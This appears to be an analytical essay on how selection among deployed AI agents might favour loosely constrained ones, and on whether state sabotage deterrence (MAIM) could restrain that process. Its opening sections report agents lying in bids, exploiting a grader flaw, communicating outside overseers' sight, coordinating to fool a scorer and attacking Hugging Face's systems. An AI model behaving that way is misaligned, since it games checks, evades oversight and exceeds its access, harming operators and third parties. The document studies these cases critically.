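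Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins, but their agents were deceptive from the start. Before any rewriting, at least 84% of single-round bids contained a falsehood. Agents with guidance to be honest were deceptive too. Two of them, Gemini and Kimi, made more than five deceptive claims per session by the paper's count, compared with fewer than four for agents without guidance. The experiment therefore had no honest bidders that could have lost to deceptive ones. It also had only one round of rewriting and did not replace losers with copies of winners.

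In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), simulated agents gather resources and can reproduce. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most reproduced as soon as they had about the minimum energy, while others saved more first. All began with identical instructions, so even copies can come to behave differently. Because resources were abundant, the test could not show which strategy would win.

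### Agents that copy one another

Behaviour can also spread directly from agent to agent. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and instructed them not to cheat. In the first hour they solved 37 problems properly. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and because every accepted proof went into a shared library, others could see the trick and copy it. Over the next 27 minutes, the group used the flaw to get the remaining 34 accepted.

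Only 14% of the agents cheated, 9% willingly and 5% after some hesitation. Another 24% refused and protested, and 62% never noticed. Cheating still gave agents an advantage, because an accepted proof removed the problem from the pool, wasting honest agents' work on it. Some of the hesitant agents began to cheat after losing problems this way. The advantage fits Brennan and colleagues' model, in which a scorer that checks only for success favours rule-breakers. However, nobody replaced the honest agents with copies of the cheats, though a developer who had used the scores to decide which agents to copy would have done so unknowingly.

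The Hugging Face incident was much larger, and nobody had set it up as an experiment. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traces the incident to May 2026, when an agent in training could not find a file it needed. The agent left a note in a shared software store, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found these notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. In early July the agents' activity put the store out of service. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages, and resumed testing the next day. By the evening of 8 July, agents had built a new board by a different method.

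OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI gave METR's investigators about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

Many of the tasks were impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and according to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. The agents worked together to fool the automatic scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. They got into some of Hugging Face's internal systems before the company shut them out.

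### Did later agents inherit anything?

Incidents amount to evolution only if something is retained from one to the next. The July agents could not have read the messages from May and June, because OpenAI had erased them. METR found that the agent that founded the main board did not know of another board set up five hours earlier.

The habit of communicating may have persisted in the model itself. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that training had occasionally rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and thinks this probably made agents more likely to come up with the idea of a message board in July. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

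Models could plausibly inherit habits this way, but OpenAI has not compared the model with one trained without access to a board. Copies of one model are also likely to come up with the same ideas independently. Clark reports that in June other agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, left 18,000 posts on a German wiki to trade answers and ways around their restrictions. They could have inherited this behavior or come up with it independently.

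The evidence of copying is much stronger within the July group. The founder of the main board was running out of its computing budget when a new agent with the same task and a far larger budget appeared. The founder sent it a file of notes and findings. The successor issued roughly a tenth of the board's work assignments while it was active.

Conventions also spread by imitation. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent did the same, apparently independently, and this time others replied. The next day a third agent inspected a mailbox, noted in its reasoning that this was a new convention, and made its own. By 13 July mailboxes held more than 19,000 messages. This small case has variation, copying and unequal success, and investigators can use the agents' recorded reasoning to tell imitation from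 reinvention.

After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, some agents started adding cryptographic signatures to their messages, and the practice seems to have outlasted those agents. METR found that a later group discovered the board and adopted the practice, but it did not investigate further because this happened after the period it had agreed to study. METR also relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and these systems sometimes made mistakes.

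Agents can also leave things for their successors outside a company's systems. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which AISI gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to Scientific American, the agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the tests in 10 of 122 runs, and some agents left accounts and materials online that later agents could reuse. This makes retention possible, but it is not evidence that any later agent used those accounts or materials.

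In all these cases, notes, tricks and customs multiplied, but no agent gained extra copies by doing well. OpenAI's researchers decided how many agents to start and which model to run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. OpenAI later deactivated the research model. METR did not examine whether the model's traits could have reached OpenAI's products indirectly, for example if the model had generated training data for other models.

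### Which conditions the evidence meets

The findings support variation, retention and differential fitness to very different degrees:

| Finding | Variation | Retention | Differential fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou's training | Two messages for each item | Training on the preferred message | Audiences preferred most trained models |
| US firms' use of open-weight models | Models differ in price and adaptability | Firms run and alter copies | Cheap, adaptable models spread |
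| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One model fell short of the standard | Not tested | The developer withheld it |
| Pilgrim and colleagues' markets | Rewritten instructions | Instructions pass to new agents | Unprofitable agents disappear |
| Ying and colleagues' bidding | Different strategies | One rewriting of an agent's own instructions | Clients chose the winners |
| DeepMind's mathematics test | Cheats and objectors | Agents copied the trick | Cheats gained credit, not copies |
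| Hugging Face incident | Competing customs | Notes and imitation, perhaps training | Some customs spread, but agents did not multiply |

Only Pilgrim and colleagues show all three conditions operating among agents and compare the result with a population under no selection, but they used an artificial market where nobody read the answers. None of the studies follows agents in commercial use through several rounds of customers' choices while recording their traits, their success and what their successors inherited. Without such records, we cannot tell whether an agent with loose limits has an advantage of 20%, as in the worked example, or 5%, or none. The studies also don't provide an estimate of how much that advantage would shrink if companies or states competed less fiercely.

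## How deterrence between states is meant to work, and at what it is aimed

A threat of sabotage could weaken selection among deployed AI agents by easing competition between states. To do so, it must deter the governments that receive it, and it must cover the activity in which selection takes place or at least affect it indirectly. Critics of Hendrycks and colleagues have mostly asked whether the threat would work, and several think it would only delay a determined rival.

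### From suspicion to restraint

The sequence begins when a state suspects that a rival is close to an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an owner who makes 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Other states would worry because a recursion can turn a short lead into a long one. If it made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. Companies have such speeds in mind. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in their September 2025 reply to critics that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed doing a decade's research in a year or even a month.

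The state fears both that its rival will succeed in building a superintelligence and that the rival will lose control of it. Success could give the rival a strategic monopoly, meaning enough power to impose its will on all others, perhaps with missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence. A loss of control would threaten even the rival's allies, so they might object too. Assurances would do little to calm either fear. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia.

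A government with these fears would look more closely at the rival's projects. Spying on rivals' technology and preparing attacks on it are already routine work for intelligence services and military hackers. The government would then make clear which activities it would not accept. If the rival carried on, the government would climb an escalation ladder, a series of responses that become more damaging and more open. The ladder runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and, at the top, hostilities that go beyond AI. A ladder gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the threatening state show its resolve in small steps, as David Abecassis explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

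A rival that expects all this should decide that the project isn't worth the trouble. The United States and China would threaten each other this way, so neither would have to rely on the other's good intentions.

The standoff lasts only while each side can see and damage the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect AI development in ways that rivals could read as a drastic escalation. For those who prefer this standoff to a race, IAPS suggests building data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that a laboratory would need enough security to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but not so much that a rival government could no longer monitor its work and interfere. They think projects are probably easy to see and sabotage as long as training takes many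 thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

### Stopping an attempt before it succeeds

During the Cold War, each superpower tolerated the other's nuclear weapons because it could still have destroyed the other after being attacked. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states object to a rival building advanced AI at all. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

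Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes someone expect an act to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes them expect to end up worse off even if it succeeds. Nuclear retaliation is punishment. Sabotage of an AI project is mainly denial, but it becomes punishment near the top of the escalation ladder, where the rival could lose things unrelated to AI. Strategists often consider denial more stable, although it is weak unless failure is nearly certain.

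Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear retaliation dependable. An attack would be unmistakable, visible in time and traceable to the country that launched it. Enough weapons would survive to strike back, and they would very probably get through. The weapons are also hard to lose control of, and both sides know all this. Wildeford and Delaney find each of these features missing or doubtful for AI.

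Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics are judging pre-emption by the standards of retaliation. They are right that sabotage can stop a project even if the victim never learns who was responsible, and that the saboteur does not need forces that could survive a first strike. But to stop a project in time, a state still has to recognise it and have an attack that works, so the other doubts remain.

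Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a matter of policy. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the temptation to strike comes from the race itself, and that escalation ladders and inspections would restrain it.

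Their disagreement is partly about how suddenly AI could upset the balance of power. If a recursion could upset it within a year, states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. In that case, a doctrine of sabotage could create fears that the technology alone would not.

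Mazarr would prefer that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI and make their own systems and societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, and aims to avoid disrupting American technological progress. Both plans use deterrence to prevent attacks on AI development rather than to slow that development, so anyone who hopes deterrence will provide more time needs something closer to MAIM.

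### How likely must sabotage be?

Suppose a government is deciding whether to continue an AI project or halt it. Compared with halting, success would be worth 100 and sabotage would cost 60, in whatever units the government uses to weigh its interests. If p is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the expected gain from continuing is:

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 60

This is zero when p equals 100/(100 + 60), or 62.5%. A government that goes by the average outcome will halt only if it thinks sabotage is more likely than that. For any gain G and loss C, the threat deters when p exceeds G/(G + C). The table gives examples.

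| Situation | Gain from success | Loss from sabotage | Sabotage deters if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 100 | 60 | 62.5% |
| Sabotage costs little more than halting | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Leaders think national survival is at stake | 1,000 | 60 | 94% |
| Attacks would spread beyond the project | 100 | 300 | 25% |

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argue that halting would involve "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the country loses its programme either way. If sabotage leaves the country only 10 worse off than halting would, it deters only if it is more than 91% likely. If sabotage leaves the country no worse off, even a slim chance of success makes it worth carrying on.

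Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a rival determined to race, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would have less left for research. This spending would also make the rival easier to deter. If protection costs 20 whether or not an attack comes, the chance of sabotage needed to deter the rival falls from 91% to 73%, or (100 − 20)/(100 + 10). But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed, so the reply holds only if protection is expensive relative to how much it reduces that likelihood. They think it is, since the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be put underground easily.

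They also expect early, limited attacks to show how seriously a state takes the matter and to push the rival towards less risky methods. A rival that ignored them would confirm its hostile intentions and justify stronger measures. If those measures raised the rival's loss to 300, a 25% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it. Abecassis thinks an effective threat would probably have to include this kind of punishment, because sabotaging the project alone would only delay it. He counts this against MAIM because such punishment would bring the two states much closer to war.

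The gain is just as uncertain as the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as lasting dominance, which may make leaders who believe them want it more. Abecassis points out that with such stakes, delay alone looks like a weak deterrent. But leaders who take loss of control seriously should value the prize less. If they value success at 100 but see a 10% chance that a finished project ends in a disaster with a loss of 500, finishing it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Against a loss of 60, a 40% chance of sabotage is then enough to deter them. Abecassis also grants that cautious leaders may hold back even when the average outcome favours going on.

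### Would a rival notice, act and succeed?

For sabotage to stop a project, another state has to notice it, decide to attack and succeed. Even good odds at each stage can leave the overall chance too low to deter. If the racing government puts them at 90%, 80% and 80%, it will expect sabotage to stop the project 58% of the time, which is less than the 62.5% in the first example.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states would notice a rival's progress in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress on their own. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Arnold also expects progress to come in rapid spurts, spread over many laboratories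 and sites. Spying could raise tensions, because a state that watches a rival's project closely can also steal from it.

A state could mistake a rival's harmless project for a threat, or miss a real threat. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to attack, when China is only planning a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. If missing a real threat could mean permanent defeat, a nervous government may prefer to risk attacking by mistake.

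Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say this is true of any race for superintelligence. They expect deterrence to help by giving states a strong reason to agree on inspection. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but MAIM still needs good visibility to work. A government with no plans for sabotage can misread a stockpile of chips without attacking anyone, but under MAIM the same mistake could lead to an attack.

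Deciding to attack would also be hard. Governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney add that the targeted state could deter the saboteur. The first Trump administration declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

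Hendrycks and Khoja use a very similar fact for the opposite purpose, to show that vague threats can work. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that no rival has taken down the American power grid. The example is a problem for their argument, because if that threat has restrained rivals from attacking the grid, it could also restrain them from attacking the data centres that the grid supplies.

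An attack might also fail. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Abecassis adds that developers can return to a saved copy of a model if they find that someone has tampered with it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development in both countries but never halted it.

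Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are unusually exposed to sabotage, because security at most laboratories is lax and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Such measures could delay superintelligence but not rule it out for good. A delay might be enough for their purposes, because they want MAIM to hold for some years while states work towards a more stable arrangement.

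In the IAPS review of the debate, Oscar Delaney, Wildeford's co-author, later put a 70% chance on China expecting near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, he thought it 60% likely to carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM is correct as a forecast. The figures are one person's judgement, but Delaney takes the idea seriously and had read the replies.

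### Where to draw the line

A red line is an act that a state says or implies will trigger its response. Abecassis argues that deterrence works only if the rival cannot reach its goal without crossing the line, the threatening state can tell when the rival crosses it, and both sides know where it is.

He thinks an intelligence recursion makes a poor red line because it comes so late. By the time a rival has fully autonomous AI researchers, there may be little time left to respond. The rival can also approach the line in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing. AI systems already speed up AI research, and each new one may speed it up a little more, so no single improvement looks worth a war. An earlier red line has other problems. Training a model to be better at programming will probably make it better at AI research too, even if the company doesn't intend that. A model can also gain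 abilities after training, through further tuning or better tools, in ways its developers don't foresee.

Abecassis also finds the argument for inspection circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But to make that threat, a state needs to be able to detect when a rival crosses a given line, and it may be unable to do so without inspections.

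Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would have time to act, because most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. Laws constrain people even with vague words such as "reasonable", and states can explain their limits through continuing talks or early, minor attacks. They accept that "AGI", or human-level AI, means too little to serve as a line.

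Espionage could make this circularity less of a problem, because a state might learn enough from spies to make a first, rough threat and then trade restraint for better access. Salami slicing, in which a rival advances by small steps, is harder to answer. A vague red line may make the rival cautious, but it may also make the threatening state hesitate, because its officials can reasonably decide at each step to wait for the next one.

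Abecassis prefers to draw the line earlier, at activities that outsiders can see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also change the purpose of deterrence from policing the last stages of advanced AI development to preventing that development altogether.

### What computing power gives away

Hendrycks and colleagues treat computing power as the most reliable indicator of AI capability. That would help deterrence because large data centres are hard to hide, but a rival cannot tell what the chips are doing just by seeing the data centre.

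A rival may not notice a training run. If a run takes 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 29,000 chips would finish it in 100 days. That is less than 6% of the chips at a company that has 500,000, most of them busy with customers' requests. A rival could see the building and its power lines by satellite, but not which racks were training a new model.

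Better algorithms make the measure even less reliable. If a state set its red line at a certain number of operations, it would have to keep lowering the line as developers learned to get the same results with fewer. A line based on what leading American models required could have missed a model like DeepSeek's R1. Arnold therefore wants states to track not only hardware but also new algorithms, model designs and more efficient uses of data. These are much harder to observe from outside than hardware, and a state would probably need informants or access to a laboratory's records.

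Computing power is still a useful clue, because a recursion would need chips to run thousands of AI researchers and their experiments as well as to train models. A rival can use it to work out which companies could attempt a recursion, but not whether one has begun, because chips used to answer customers' questions during the day could run AI researchers at night.

### Which danger the threat covers

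Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways in which people could lose control of AI, and assign a different part of their strategy to each.

| Danger | How it comes about | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in a recursion | AI systems design their successors with little human oversight | Deterrence |
| Unleashed agents | Someone releases a capable agent without safeguards | Nonproliferation |
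| Erosion of control | Competitors hand more and more decisions to AI | Competitiveness |

The division makes sense if the purpose is to match each danger with the people who cause it. A recursion on the feared scale would need a large and expensive project, which a rival state could threaten. One reckless person can release an agent, and the best protection is to keep the most dangerous models and chips away from such people. Erosion of control has no comparable culprit, and the response to it, competitiveness, is domestic policy advice that involves no threat to anyone abroad.

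Selection among deployed agents belongs mostly to the third danger. The firms that drop a strict agent for a looser one are competitors handing work to AI on terms that suit them. This can happen without anyone releasing an agent without safeguards or automating AI research. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, draws a similar distinction in its list of catastrophic risks, which includes preventive war and gradual takeover. In a preventive war, a state attacks to keep a rival from obtaining powerful AI. In a gradual takeover, every system does what its user wants, but competition leads people to rely on AI more and more until they have lost control of society. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the risks on their list rest on substantially different assumptions. If so, success against one risk is weak evidence of success against another.

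Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to leave everyday AI services alone. They propose that states learn to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses, with the help of inspections, so that they are less likely to attack data centres that only run consumer services. This is a sensible way to avoid needless harm and escalation, but it also means that deterrence, if it works as they intend, will spare the market in which customers choose between agents.

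Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could make the distinction accurately and in time. A mistaken attack could disrupt the market, but it would not select against loose agents. In the example of 80 strict and 20 loose deployments, suppose an attack on a data centre shuts down half of each. That leaves 40 strict and 10 loose deployments, the same proportion as before. In terms of the Price equation, the attack lowers average fitness, but the covariance between fitness and looseness stays at zero because both kinds lose the same share. Selection then resumes among the remaining deployments.

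### A process with no one to threaten

To extend its threats to cover the spread of loosely constrained agents in a rival country, a state would need to pick an act to forbid. In the worked example, loose agents end up with most of the market, but their share never rises by more than five percentage points in a single round, so no single round marks the takeover. This only partly resembles salami slicing, because a government that slices has a plan it could give up, while the slices here are separate purchases by firms that may never have heard of one another.

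The threat would also have to be aimed at someone able to act on it. A government can order a laboratory to stop a training run, at least if it has the legal power. To curb loose agents, it would have to change what thousands of buyers choose, and both it and the threatening state might have trouble knowing whether it had succeeded. The threatening state could count data centres from above, but it could not easily see a firm's instructions to its agent, which are a few lines of private text.

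The best case for trying anyway is Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of vague threats. IAPS gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia is probably more careful because it does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot one down. A state might likewise warn that it would not tolerate a rival whose economy was slipping out of human control. But unlike a pilot, who can turn back when unsure where the limit lies, a marketing manager who does not know how many loose agents a foreign power will accept has no reason to think that one more will matter.

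The decision rule gives the same result for a single firm. Suppose that choosing a looser agent carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of provoking sabotage against the firm. The loss from sabotage would have to be about 10,000 times the gain from the looser agent to deter it. Even 1 in 10,000 is a high estimate, because the firm shares the blame with every other buyer and a foreign state has no reason to single it out.

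States also have less motive to deter the spread of untrustworthy agents. A state fears a rival's recursion because it could lose everything within months, but it may welcome the gradual spread of such agents in a rival's economy, or at least see no reason to risk war over it. Its own firms are probably buying similar agents for similar reasons. It would have more cause for alarm if the rival's armed forces began to hand over decisions about weapons to agents. Even then, any response would be to a particular military deployment that a government had ordered, and the commercial market would stay the same.

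Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive so gradually that there will be no obvious threshold at which to attack. If he is right, the same difficulties apply to the danger that deterrence does cover. A recursion, unlike a market, would still have an owner who could stop it. But if companies automate their research task by task to keep up with one another, that owner may find it as hard as a foreign government does to tell when the recursion began.

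## What deterrence does to competition between states and between companies

A threat against a foreign superintelligence project could also affect the market for ordinary agents. Economic and international competition both intensify selection, but deterrence between states directly affects only international competition. It could ease that competition if governments stop fearing that a rival's small lead will become permanent dominance. It could also shift the rivalry to other fields, where countries would deploy more agents and let them make more decisions.

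### Why a small lead might matter less

Governments that fear a rival's lead accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. In Hendrycks's wartime example, leaders may take a 10% chance of losing control to avoid certain defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and contrast such gambles with the first atomic test. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and J. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable. Compton answered three in a million, which makes the 10% risk in Hendrycks's example about 33,000 times his limit.

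If governments expected sabotage to defeat any bid for a strategic monopoly, they would not need to gamble like this to keep a rival from winning one. Slightly better models would not give a rival the power to dictate terms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that small leads matter less than people suppose even without a policy of deterrence. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. Overpowering a rival may take a lead of, say, fifteen levels, which is hard to open while rivals can steal the leader's models. Advocates of racing seem to assume that, once a country reaches a certain level, a lead of one level is enough.

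Some people in the industry see even a modest lead as decisive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also count. A lead may also matter to governments because it looks permanent. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement on the pace of AI development that would keep it permanently behind. Deterrence would therefore ease competition more when the two countries are close than when one is trailing and expects to stay there.

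If deterrence eases the race between states, it could change how governments treat unsafe systems at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a cycle in which each nation drops AI rules to get ahead, leaving all of them more vulnerable and benefiting companies that prefer freedom to accountability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed some rules, including rules on copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. That argument would be much weaker if neither country could win the race.

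A government under less pressure could also hold back an AI system that tests show to be dangerous. Much AI safety research consists of such tests, which are of little use if nobody is willing to act on the results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race weakens that willingness and leaves less time for the research itself. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

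### Is restraint the rational choice?

Whether governments would ease off depends on what each expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the view they oppose, that a country should race no matter what its rival does. They give each outcome a payoff and revise the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table shows one country's payoffs, and the game is the same for its rival.

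| Stage of the argument | Neither races | This country races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of deterrence and cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets more by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. The bottom row is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each country now does best to hold back if its rival does, and to race if its rival races. An essay in Fortune (2026) applies the same game to the United States and China, where the stag is partly preventing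 shared mistakes, such as a reckless use of AI in a conflict.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters. Taken at face value, though, the numbers show how much trust a stag hunt requires. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. In the bottom row:

- holding back is worth 5p + 0 × (1 − p) = 5p
- racing is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Holding back is better than racing when p, the probability that the rival holds back, is above one third. In the row above, holding back is worth 3p and racing is still worth 1 + 2p, so holding back is never better, and it equals racing only when the rival is certain to hold back. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on the last revision, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. It also depends on good information about the rival. As Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never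 trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control.

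Root's last step resembles Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first revision. Restraint starts to look rational when leaders believe a race endangers the winner as well as the loser. Leaders who see AI mainly as a source of power will stay closer to the top row. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) starts from AI's potential to increase a state's power.

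Deterrence can change even the top row, because it lets a country that holds back act against a rival that races. Suppose its attempt to sabotage a lone racer succeeds with probability s. If it succeeds, it gets 3, as though neither had raced, and the racer gets 0. Ignoring the cost of the attack, racing alone is now worth 4 × (1 − s), and holding back against a racer is worth 3s. With s at 70%, racing alone yields 1.2, compared with 3 from mutual restraint, and holding back against a racer yields 2.1, compared with 2 from joining the race. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither country needs to trust the other.

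The result depends on sabotage hurting the racer. If sabotage only cancels the project and leaves the racer with 3, racing alone is worth 4 − s, which is at least as good as holding back. RAND's researchers raised this objection against the whole scheme.

If the threat does work, each country has to slow its own AI development as well as its rival's, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count mutual deterrence as a kind of racing. They expect the slowdown to be temporary, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers advance without huge data centres. They also do not recommend deterrence, partly because it could lead to war.

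### The competitor across town

Suppose two advertising agencies in the same city compete for a client. One of them switches to a cheaper AI agent with looser limits and offers a lower price. The other will lose the client unless it does something similar. This remains true if the United States and China deter each other from building superintelligence, because the pressure on the second agency comes from its local competitor.

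Hendrycks and colleagues describe this kind of pressure in their account of erosion of control. In it, AI systems start with emails and administrative tasks, go on to supervise departments and manage supply chains, and end up making decisions that human managers used to make, while people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. The account doesn't mention foreign countries, and all of it could happen inside one country that had no rivals.

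Deterrence could still ease the pressure on the two agencies indirectly. A government that worries less about China may be readier to enforce its laws against companies that use AI to break them. If the looser agent's advantage came from unlawful shortcuts, enforcement would reduce it. But deterrence only removes an excuse for inaction. The government would still have to write the rules, pay inspectors and withstand lobbying from companies that have other reasons to dislike regulation.

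Deterrence would more directly ease the pressure on firms whose competitors are foreign and on those that supply the armed forces. A drone manufacturer might keep a slower agent with better safeguards if its government no longer demanded results regardless of the consequences. An exporter would benefit less, because customers abroad would still compare prices, whatever their governments had agreed about superintelligence.

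The companies that develop AI take part in the race between countries, but they also compete with one another for customers, investors and staff. By September 2026, the heads of rival companies were calling for restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Connor Martin, explains why their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Deterrence might intensify their competition over deployed agents. A company that cannot hope to win everything with a superintelligence has to earn money by selling products, and it can run agents for customers on the chips it would have used for a recursion.

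### Where the rivalry goes

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy that, in their words, "channels great-power rivalry into increasing power and resilience" rather than ending it. They argue that a country can make a breakthrough and still fall behind if it is slow to use it. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany adopted tanks more systematically and had overtaken Britain by the Second.

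Their advice to governments covers several fields:

- **Drones:** Countries should secure their own supply, because many depend on Chinese manufacturers for important parts and could lose access in a crisis.
- **Command and control:** Armed forces should carefully bring AI into the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders, because AI can sort through battlefield data faster than officers can.
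- **Cyberattack:** AI hackers that are faster and cheaper than people could greatly expand what an army can do.
- **Chips:** Governments should subsidise factories for advanced AI chips at home, because the world relies on Taiwan for them and China might invade it.
- **Scientists:** The United States should make immigration easier for AI researchers, many of whom report serious difficulties with it.

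These measures would have quite different effects on selection. Easier immigration has no obvious effect on which agents firms prefer. Chip factories would add capacity. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that once agents do valuable work, a country's economic power will depend on how many chips it has, because a large group of capable agents can rival a skilled workforce. More chips mean more agents in use, but a chip can run an agent with strict limits as easily as one with loose limits.

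Military adoption affects selection much more directly, because armies judge their equipment against an enemy's and being slower can mean defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that events could move too fast for real review, reducing a human supervisor to clicking "accept, accept, accept". They also warn that a small error by an AI system could grow into a "flash war" before anyone steps in, by analogy with the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. In their chapter on losing control, they describe governments becoming dependent on automated defence because a force without it would be outmatched. The military adoption they recommend, with conditions, is therefore part of the process they fear.

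### Stability above, conflict below

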